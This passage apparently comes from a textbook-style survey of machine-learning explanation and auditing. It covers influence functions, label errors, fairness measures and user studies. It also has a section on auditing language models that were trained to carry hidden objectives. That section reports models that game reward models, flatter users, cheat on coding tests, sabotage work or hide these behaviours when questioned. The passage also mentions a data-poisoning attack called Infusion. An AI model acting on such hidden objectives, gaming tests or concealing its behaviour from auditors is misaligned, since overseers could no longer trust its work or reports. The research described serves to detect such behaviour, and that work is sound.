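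The new method still misses many of the labels that people would find hardest to judge. On a version of the data with 100 categories, it found 54% of the errors between unrelated categories but only 28% of those between similar ones.

A developer who controls training can find wrong labels with a simpler method than influence functions. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) found that no single method was best across image and tabular data. The most reliable one averages the network's predictions over all of training, then compares the average for the recorded label with the highest average among the other labels. It requires no Hessian and no extra training runs. Influence functions can also find wrong labels, but these results give little reason to prefer them when a record of training is available.

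### Fragile estimates in deep networks

Influence estimates may rank wrong labels well without predicting the effects of retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested these predictions by removing each of the 40 most influential training examples for a test image and training further from the existing parameters. The table shows the correlation between estimated and actual changes for the test image with the highest loss, and lists the networks from smallest to deepest.

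| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. The correlations also depended on training settings. For a tiny network that classified iris flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 when training penalised large parameters and 0.51 when it did not.

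Each figure in the table comes from one test image and 40 training examples, so small differences between networks mean little. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of network size. This removes one piece of evidence that influence estimates get worse as networks grow, but their own estimates did become much worse on larger networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

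They also questioned using retraining as the ground truth. Basu and colleagues had noticed the problem themselves. When they trained their ImageNet model for two more passes through the complete data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A comparison with retraining can therefore measure the effect of extra training more than that of a missing example.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offer a deeper reply. They divide the mismatch into five parts:

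- retraining may start from scratch, while the estimate starts from the current parameters;
- damping, a correction that makes the Hessian usable, keeps the parameters close to where they were;
- the original training may have stopped early;
- the estimate replaces a curved response with a straight line;
- the software solves the resulting equation only approximately.

The straight-line approximation caused the whole error in the averaging example. In most of the neural networks that Bae and colleagues tested, however, the last two parts of the error were at least ten times smaller than the others. They conclude that influence functions instead accurately estimate how the network would adjust to losing an example if it had to keep its predictions close to the current ones.

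That answer may be good enough for deciding which labels a person should check first. It is less useful to a developer who plans to delete 500 examples and retrain from scratch. That developer needs the answer to the original question, and the only safe way to get it is to train the new model and compare it with the old one.

### Labels that affect a disparity

The same mathematics can trace a difference between groups instead of a single wrong prediction. Adebayo replaces the test loss in the influence formula with a measure of how badly the model performs for one group:

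effect of adding weight to z ≈ −∇D(group) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

where D could be the group's false positive rate or its calibration error. Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from what happens. If 50% of the applicants with a predicted repayment chance of 70% repay, the model is badly calibrated for them. A second version of the formula estimates the effect of changing an example's label.

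For tasks such as predicting income, Adebayo flipped 10% of the training labels, ranked the examples by their influence on calibration error and inspected the top 50. Depending on the dataset, this ranking was 10% to 40% better at identifying flipped labels than the alternatives, which included ranking by influence on ordinary test loss. Adebayo suggests that ranking by loss failed because modern models memorise their data. That explanation seems unlikely here because the model was logistic regression, which can't memorise hundreds of thousands of people from a few columns of data.

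The test also gives little indication of how many errors the method would miss. In one income dataset, about 19,600 of the 195,665 training labels were wrong. Even if all of the method's top 50 examples were mislabeled, they would make up only 0.3% of the errors.

In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) then tried to repair the labels automatically. With 20% of labels wrong, they flipped the labels of the 20% of examples that most influenced calibration error and trained the model a little longer. Calibration improved for every group, and the smallest group improved most.

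They also prove that, under certain assumptions, relabelling examples with a harmful influence can't make a group's expected calibration error worse. But the theorem doesn't require the original labels to be wrong. Automatic relabelling could therefore improve the measure by replacing correct labels with wrong ones, so a person should check the proposed changes against what really happened.

### What removal and relabelling can repair

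Correcting scattered mistakes can greatly improve accuracy. When Li and colleagues removed the examples they had flagged and retrained networks, test accuracy rose in all 22 settings, by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Removing the same number of random examples didn't help.

Consistent mistakes are much harder to find because each one fits with the others. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that self-influence detects errors only if most labels are correct and the errors aren't systematic. Suppose the numbers to average were 20, 20, 20, 20 and 1, and only the 1 was correct. The average would be 16.2, and the 1 would have by far the highest self-influence.

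A biased clerk can produce this pattern in loan records. If the clerk recorded many of group B's repaid loans as defaults, the few correct records might look like the outliers. If the same clerk labelled the test data, a model that predicted the false defaults would also appear well calibrated. Adebayo and colleagues found that test-label errors distort measured calibration more for small groups than for large ones, so audits are most likely to be misleading for the groups that most need them to be accurate.

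Sometimes the influential examples are all labeled correctly. The four children in the hospital data had accurate records, and deleting those records would have left the model with no children to learn from. The remedy was to restore the missing children's records or collect more.

Even with perfect labels, someone still has to choose a fairness measure. Critics of COMPAS, for example, objected to its error rates, so an influence score based on calibration would not have addressed their complaint.

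### Language models

Language models learn mostly from passages with no separate label to correct. Developers usually want to know which passages led to an answer or a recurring behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines the target of attribution as any measurable behaviour, such as total loss over a set of test examples, instead of a single prediction.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two kinds of test. One checks whether attribution scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. The other checks whether known supporting examples, such as documents containing a fact the model has stated, rank first. Success on the second kind is easier to verify than finding the source of an unexplained fault, because the experimenters already know which documents should be found.

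Redundant documents make both tasks harder. If 100 documents state the same false claim, removing one may have no effect, so a score based on removal could be close to zero for each.

A training example may also score high for an irrelevant reason. *Under the Influence* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations of pretraining (a model's initial training) for not verifying that high-scoring examples had the property under study. For instance, if a model gives dangerous medical advice in French, the top-ranked documents might share only a language with the answer. Deleting them could make the model's French worse without making its advice safer.

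Changing the training data based on the scores is a stronger test than reading the documents, and the results so far are discouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting a language model's training data. It also describes an attack called Infusion, which uses influence functions to choose and alter training examples. The attack reliably changed the behaviour of image models, but its effects faded when language models trained for longer.

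The amount of computation needed for data attribution depends on how many outputs someone wants to explain and how many training documents could have caused them. The method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes two altered copies of the model, one adjusted towards an output and one away from it, and compares every training example's loss under both. Searching a million documents this way takes two million loss calculations for each output, on top of making the copies. The method also requires the model's parameters and training data, so an outside auditor without them can't use it.

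Different methods can also point to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data. For example, a company accused of relying on an author's books could publish only the results from the method that gave those books the lowest scores.

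## Experiments on language models: hidden behaviours and hiring bias

A language model can write out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, which seems to explain its output. Developers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes each word. To test such explanations, researchers have planted behaviours in language models, much as they planted hospital tags in X-ray classifiers, and asked people or other language models to find them.

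### Stated reasoning and internal readings

A model's stated reasoning is output like any other, so it may leave out something that affected the answer or give a reason that had no effect on it. To check, a developer can change the supposed cause in the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

Activations need translating before anyone can read them. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few items from a long learned list:

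h ≈ b + Σ aᵢ dᵢ

Here h is the activation, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and most of the aᵢ are zero. A person or another language model then labels each direction, called a feature, by reading the passages in which its aᵢ is largest. TCAV could test for a hospital tag only if the user supplied tags as a concept. A sparse autoencoder learns its own directions, so in principle it could reveal a concept nobody had thought of.

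This hope has attracted a lot of research. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with concept-based methods, including sparse autoencoders, while 18% dealt with feature attribution.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text back into an activation. Better reconstructions earned a higher reward. The reconstructions reached 0.6 to 0.8 on a measure like the R² of a global surrogate.

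A description can contain false statements even when the activation is reconstructed well from it. The tool sometimes describes phrases that never appeared in the prompt, so its developers look for recurring themes and check them by other means. In one check, the description suggested that the model was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the edited text back into an activation and fed the difference into the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

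### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested such tools by training a model to have a hidden objective and challenging teams to find it. The model was first trained on invented documents listing 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases. To win, a team had to discover that the odd behaviours all came from a single objective, which was to give the kinds of answers that, according to the model's training, reward models score highly.

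*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Access seems to have mattered. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that one successful team had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send prompts and read replies. But a single failure could also reflect the team's skill or luck, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data.

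Later experiments replaced the teams with agents, language models that can use tools and plan an investigation. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won the same game 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance of winning, at least one would win 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise the right report. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

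Winning depended on internal tools and a program that searched the training data by meaning, which may have done much the same job. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the test model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way of searching those documents. That would still help a developer, who has the data, but an outside auditor might not be able to build such a tool.

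*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that agents using the autoencoder without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without it, even when those agents had other internal tools. The autoencoder was trained on general text, but it started as a copy of the test model and so carried over some knowledge of the invented documents. This is an improvement on a difficult task, although the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The autoencoder helped them connect a quirk to the underlying objective, but it did not help them find significantly more of the individual quirks. When agents could search only the collection that contained the invented documents, they often found the answer almost immediately and gained nothing from the autoencoder.

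### Internal tools and prompting on 56 models

Because a single test model might happen to suit one tool, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right, so the success rates are higher than they would be with a single guess.

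| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that got the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplied the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Reports of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three helpers only wrote prompts and collected the replies, so they needed no access to activations. Agents that had to use the same prompting techniques without a helper did no better than with ordinary chat. They often ignored the techniques or used them badly.

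Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model is running. The version in the table made results worse because steered models often produced false confessions to faults, which the agents wasted effort investigating. A heat map can mislead in a similar way by making a normal classifier look suspicious.

How much internal tools helped also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. On the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on comparable models that had learned from example conversations. On models trained more strongly not to admit the behaviour, the tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points.

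Sparse autoencoders had their best result on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this scepticism in one of 16 attempts. Features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in eight. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two prompting helpers, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

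Another model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder showed features about competitive programming in this model, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating, so an explanation can contain the right clue without helping the investigator.

Better design can change how the tools rank. Honesty steering did badly in *AuditBench*, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83% to 91% with an improved version, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. These figures cover only models that had learned from documents. The best prompting helper had scored 83% to 87% on the same kinds of models, so the improved steering was about as good as prompting on the models where both did best.

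People can also find planted behaviour from conversations alone. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) studied five versions of a Claude model, three of them trained to openly sabotage work at Anthropic. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and a human researcher used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours.

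The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the averages also included a lot of unrelated misbehaviour, which even the two harmless models showed. The researcher found the other saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Averaging causes the same difficulty in a partial dependence plot, and the remedy there is similar: going back to individual cases.

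### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to see in activations, because narrow training can leave a concept active even when the prompt doesn't refer to it. An investigator can then look for whatever seems out of place. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that examine a model's internals also help with behaviour that arises naturally.

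In one of their examples, a model called Gemma 3 explained code in which the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma described a range that stopped at about 10. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers' program renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 replies, so the misleading names were a cause of the error.

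The program ran thousands of investigations like this, mostly on real users' conversations. The researchers then showed another language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. That model made some predictions from the conversation alone and others with help from a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle.

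None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, they changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The results were similar for a second model and with three makes of predictor. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

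Three of the four researchers had also helped develop the natural language autoencoder, so they had no obvious interest in a negative result. But the predictor could only read activations, because letting it alter them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Tools that change the model's internal state might do better. In practice, anyone who can run the model can try the edit, as the program did for about one to two dollars per investigation.

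Karvonen and colleagues also ran their program on models that reason in writing before they answer, and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from that reasoning. They then trained models to predict how edits would change the models' own answers. The models improved considerably, but a different model trained on the same examples predicted those answers just as well. The improvement is therefore not evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

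### Simpler probes and the case for discovery

Sparse autoencoders also face competition from probes, simple classifiers that learn to recognise a concept from labelled activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two on many datasets, including some with few examples or wrong labels. Autoencoder features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. This is a serious problem for using autoencoders to detect a known concept, since a probe takes much less compute to train.

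Researchers still developing internal tools can reply that a probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already have the concept in mind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their tool mainly for suggesting hypotheses to check in other ways. Their best example is a defect that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had become fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

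Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary. They gave two older models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, short descriptions of this and three other published examples and asked for five possible causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts on every example. For the language switching, the published cause was Opus 4.1's first guess in nine of ten attempts and Opus 4.5's in three of ten.

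The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have hinted at them through the details they chose. Four examples are also too few to show that internal tools never suggest anything new. Still, before crediting a tool with a discovery, researchers should ask whether a knowledgeable person or another language model would have thought of the same cause without it. Karvonen and colleagues accept that internal tools can be more useful for other jobs, such as scanning many conversations for something unusual.

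### Bias in hiring decisions

In hiring, the attribute to test is known in advance. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models which job applicants to interview. They used real CVs from information technology and changed only the details that suggested whether the applicant was Black or white, or male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

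These instructions worked well in a simple test: the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants was at most about 2 percentage points for four openly available models. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For one model, Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

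Asking these commercial models for their reasoning eliminated the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gaps across the experiments were about 12 points. They consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the diversity language from one company's description did not change this pattern.

How serious such a gap is depends on how many people get an interview. If a model accepts 61% of one group and 50% of the other, the ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. If it accepts 31% and 20%, the gap is still 11 points, but the ratio is 0.65, which fails.

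The models' stated reasoning never revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for words about race and gender and had GPT-4o review it, but neither method found a justification that mentioned race or gender. They then looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when only the demographic details changed. Its reasoning never mentioned those details. A recruiter reading the justifications would have seen only sensible-sounding comments on skills and experience.

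Internal access was more useful for reducing the bias. Using a separate set of artificial scenarios, the researchers calculated the average activation for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after rescaling, gave a direction u associated with race or gender. They then changed each activation v to

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is halfway between the two groups' average positions along u. Suppose those averages are 3 and 1, so b is 2. An applicant at 3.4 moves down to 2, and one at 0.8 moves up to 2. The activations no longer differ along this direction, but everything at right angles to it stays the same. The researchers made this change at every layer and for every word.

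In the four open models, the edit typically reduced the gap to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the CV's only demographic clue was membership of a college's alumni network. The models had favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The edit used a direction learned from other signs of race, so its success suggests that the models were using the college as a proxy for race, although colleges also differ in other ways.

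The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points for three of the models and by 3.7 points for the smaller of the two Gemma 3 models tested. In settings where the models had shown no bias, their average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

Paired applications, rather than explanations, revealed the bias, and the same outcome test showed that the repair had worked. Knowledge of the model's internal workings did provide a more reliable repair than telling the model to be fair. But this repair requires access to the activations, which customers of commercial models usually don't have, and someone must first decide which attribute to neutralise. The experiments covered only two racial groups and two genders, and usually left out the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would provide.

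Paired tests can also mislead, because general instability in a model can look like discrimination. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that models that retrieve and rank CVs can react as strongly to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes in race or gender. If replacing a name with one from another group changes the ranking, an auditor should therefore also try a replacement from the same group.

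More queries may help an auditor measure a gap between groups more than deeper access to the model does. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and tested how accurately an automated auditor could estimate the difference in average predictions between two groups. Extra queries and a larger auditing program improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internal layers did. For detecting lies by large language models, access to one internal layer was crucial, but further layers added little. The classifiers in the fairness test had only five input features, so the result might not hold for a language model that reads whole CVs.

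## Experiments with people who use explanations

A faithful explanation leads to a repair only if somebody reads it correctly, recognises the problem and acts on it. With the interpretable pneumonia model, a doctor has to look at the asthma term among dozens of others, see that it lowers the predicted risk, know that this is dangerous, and persuade the hospital to change the model. If the doctor has an 80% chance of completing each step, the explanation leads to a repair 41% of the time.

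Practitioners who say explanations helped them may not know how often they missed a problem. Experimenters can measure this by giving people a model with a known problem, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their dog-breed classifiers.

### Data scientists and census data

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first asked six data scientists at a large technology company which problems they often met in their work. They then built six such problems into a task using US census data, where a model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless developer might when filling in missing values. The model then treated being 38 as a strong sign of a high income.

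Eleven data scientists from the company explored the data and the model. Six had charts of an interpretable model, and five had SHAP charts of an ensemble of decision trees. The researchers asked a question about each of the six problems and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Even so, the participants noticed only 2.5 problems on average. Ten participants doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, which they could have guessed without a chart. Four noticed something odd about age 38, and only one noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names.

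The participants were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. They asked what the scores on each kind of chart meant.

| Chart | Accurate answer | Partly accurate | Only repeated the label | Did not understand |
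|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| One feature | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| Whole model | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

People often mistook the explanation scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. Someone who made this mistake with the lender's SHAP values would think −0.22 was the applicant's score.

The researchers showed about half of the participants false charts, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they weren't ignoring the charts. But they were no more likely to say they were suspicious of the data or the model, and no less willing to deploy the model. Overall, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as more ready than not.

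People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model. Participants also read the interpretable model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, which is a point in favour of interpretable models.

Some participants also drew conclusions about fairness. One decided from the SHAP ranking that the model had little racial or gender bias, but the top-ranked feature was marital status, which Begley and colleagues found could act as a proxy for sex in the same census data.

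### Ready-made charts and slower work

Everyone in the 2020 study had an explanation tool, so it can't show whether they would have done better without one. Harmanpreet Kaur, who led the study, later ran an experiment with Conrad and other colleagues that included this comparison (*Interpretability Gone Bad*, 2024). They gave 119 practitioners a similar model of the census data and five multiple-choice questions about it, such as which feature they would remove if they had to.

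| Tools provided | People | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made charts | 25 | 59% | 19.7 minutes |
| Charts of an interpretable model | 24 | 44% | 3.9 minutes |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 42% | 4.6 minutes |
| Interactive tool with an interpretable model | 22 | 41% | 3.3 minutes |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 23 | 42% | 4.6 minutes |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would score 40%. People with explanation tools did barely better than that. The researchers think the charts encouraged people to settle for the first answer that seemed good enough. Participants found interactive tools more tiring than plain charts and were no more accurate with them, although the researchers had hoped these tools would make people think harder.

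This experiment is the strongest evidence here that explanations can make people worse at understanding a model, but it mostly compares ready-made explanations with ones that people had to produce or look up themselves. People in the first group could write code to make their own charts and open hints that contained some of the same information. They used about three of the five hints on average.

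The questions may also have exaggerated the difference, because one wrong option in each was designed to look right to someone glancing at the charts, and people in the first group often had no chart. Everyone received a $25 gift card regardless of accuracy, so nobody had a financial reason to take longer. A developer responsible for a working model might be more careful.

### Looking for faults in a bird classifier

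Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues first asked 18 practitioners who work with image models how they would check a classifier (*How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, 2022). The practitioners usually looked at a few images and guessed which visual feature had caused the error, but most did not test the guess. Some wanted statistics across many images, such as how often the model used a cactus to identify a particular woodpecker.

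The researchers built a tool that combined heat maps with lists of the objects and colours that the model relied on. They compiled the lists by paying crowd workers to describe the highlighted areas. Users could also search for a feature and see which predictions involved it.

They then trained a model to recognise ten species of bird and planted several faults. Every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker included a cactus. The training photographs of pine grosbeaks showed mostly red males, so the model misclassified yellow females as American goldfinches.

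Eighteen people with machine-learning experience each spent an hour with the tool. They found and suggested suitable repairs for an average of 3.5 faults each, and the most successful found seven. The repairs were often specific. Several people suggested adding classes, such as separate ones for male and female grosbeaks. The researchers left three experienced participants out of their charts of the results because these three found fewer than two faults and didn't want to examine the model's features.

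The participants mostly searched among the model's mistakes. They rarely considered that a correct prediction might have a bad reason, such as identifying a hooded merganser by the water around it, until the researchers prompted them. Ordinary testing misses this kind of fault, so it is the kind for which developers most need explanations. A few participants found such a fault by accident. Others spotted "water" or "cactus" in the lists for the whole dataset, which suggests that a written summary can reveal faults that people wouldn't think to look for in individual heat maps.

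People also misread the explanations. Some assumed that if a prediction was correct, whatever the model relied on must be a good reason for it. One participant decided from a few images that the model relied too much on colour, found more images that seemed to confirm this, and stopped looking for anything else.

Participants without experience of image models often didn't know where to start and wanted the tool to guide them. More experienced participants tended to stay with the heat maps they already knew. Many participants wanted to move more quickly between kinds of explanation so they could use one to check an idea they got from another.

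Balayn and colleagues say that participants using the tool proposed more precise repairs than the practitioners in the earlier interviews had. The result is encouraging, but the two groups had different tasks, and no group searched for the bird classifier's faults without explanations. Someone looking through the training photographs might have noticed the cactus behind every woodpecker without them.

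### Feeling that a model is fair

Explanations can lead people to feel that a model is fair, help them judge correctly whether it is, or help them make fairer decisions when using it. These effects are easy to confuse. In their survey, Deck and colleagues similarly distinguish perceived fairness from formal measures of fairness, and noticing unfairness from reducing it.

An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. A courteous letter might persuade rejected applicants that the lender in the earlier example had treated them fairly, even though its approval rates remained just as unequal. An auditor might correctly conclude that the lender's policy was unfair but have no power to change it.

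Satisfaction questionnaires measure only feelings. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) asked ten novices and ten experts to use partial dependence plots, permutation importance and SHAP in a no-code program. Most found the explanations useful and accurate, and novices tended to rate them more highly than experts. But the participants did not have to find a fault, and all of them had explanations, so the ratings don't show whether their trust was justified.

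Two studies suggest that people's trust in a model may not be a reliable sign that the model is fair. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that greater comprehension went with lower trust when people looked at visual explanations of biased models. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) gave crowd workers explanations with different amounts of material meant to raise trust, and found that such material could win support for a discriminatory model.

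### Judging whether a prediction is fair

To test whether people judge fairness correctly, experimenters need models whose fairness they already know. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, used logistic regression on the COMPAS data to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Half of their 160 online participants saw predictions from a model trained on the original data, and the other half from a model trained on data the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias. The adjustment changed the coefficient for being African American from 0.177 to −0.036. Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation.

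| Style | Scope | Information given |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Global | How strongly each feature counts for or against a defendant |
| Demographic | Global | The share of people with each feature value who had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Local | Changes to this defendant's features that would reverse the prediction |
| Case-based | Local | How many people with the same features had the predicted outcome |

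Participants rated the fairness of six predictions. In two, changing only the defendant's race could reverse the original model's prediction. Participants rated these two as less fair than the other four, and the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. A single prediction doesn't show how much race affected it, so the explanations had probably given participants useful information.

Local explanations were better at revealing differences between individual cases. The sensitivity style was especially effective because it showed participants directly that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. Dodge and colleagues suggest that different styles may suit model-wide problems, but they report no direct comparison in which a global style exposed the original model's bias better than a local one.

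Participants' existing views affected their judgements. The roughly one-third who considered race a fair or neutral factor in predicting crime didn't rate the original model as less fair. Only participants who already objected to the use of race were worried by an explanation that mentioned it. Those who trusted machine learning in general became more confident that a prediction was fair when they saw a global explanation.

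The experiment also showed participants unfair cases more often than they occurred in the test data. Each participant saw six cases, two of them unfair, but the researchers found only 23 unfair cases among about 1,000 test cases. Someone who looked at six test cases at random would have about a 13% chance of seeing an unfair one. The researchers found all 23 by changing the defendant's race and running the model again, an outcome test that anyone with access to the model could repeat.

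*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) describes a small study of hate speech detection that measured more directly whether people judged bias correctly. Annotators rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias, and the researchers compared these ratings with the measured unfairness of the predictions. Some kinds of explanation appeared more helpful than others, but a larger study would be needed to tell how far people can rely on them.

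### Making fairer decisions

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested whether explanations change people's decisions. Participants read short biographies, saw a model's recommendation, and judged whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The model's mistakes followed gender stereotypes, in that it tended to label female professors as teachers and male teachers as professors.

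One group saw no explanation, a second saw explanations that highlighted gendered words, and a third saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job. The explanations came from two models that made the same recommendations, so any difference between the second and third groups came from the highlighting.

Participants who saw gendered words considered the model less fair and overrode it more often than those who saw relevant words. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article about the study, reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points. Overrides by the group that saw gendered words tended to go against the stereotypes, which narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women. When the explanations highlighted relevant words, people followed more of the stereotyped recommendations and the gap widened.

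Neither kind of explanation made people more accurate or helped them tell the model's good advice from its bad. The gap can narrow without either improvement. Suppose there are 100 people in each of four groups, and participants override 20 of the model's recommendations that a woman is a teacher. Ten of these overrides are right and ten are wrong.

| Error | Model alone | After the overrides |
|---|---|---|
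| Female professors classified as teachers | 20 | 10 |
| Female teachers classified as professors | 10 | 20 |
| Male professors classified as teachers | 10 | 10 |
| Male teachers classified as professors | 20 | 20 |
| All errors | 60 | 60 |

The error rates for men and women are now equal, but the total number of errors is the same, and ten female teachers who were labeled correctly before are now labeled incorrectly. Whether this is an improvement depends on the fairness measure and how much each kind of mistake matters.

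The result also suggests a risk with proxies. An explanation of the lender's formula would highlight income and postcode, both of which look relevant to a loan. If loan officers reacted as Schoeffer and colleagues' participants did, they would be more inclined to follow the formula, and its effect on group B would continue.

### Fairness charts and parole decisions

The more recent *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear benefit. In its experiment, 48 people granted or refused parole to fictional candidates based on the COMPAS data. They decided some cases alone, some with a model's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the model's supposed racial bias. The researchers balanced the cases so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending.

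They then calculated the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates, regardless of which was higher. The gap was smallest when people had the fairness charts, and the pattern was similar for sex. But participants made a different number of decisions in each part of the experiment, and this alone could have produced the result.

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and fairness chart |
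|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
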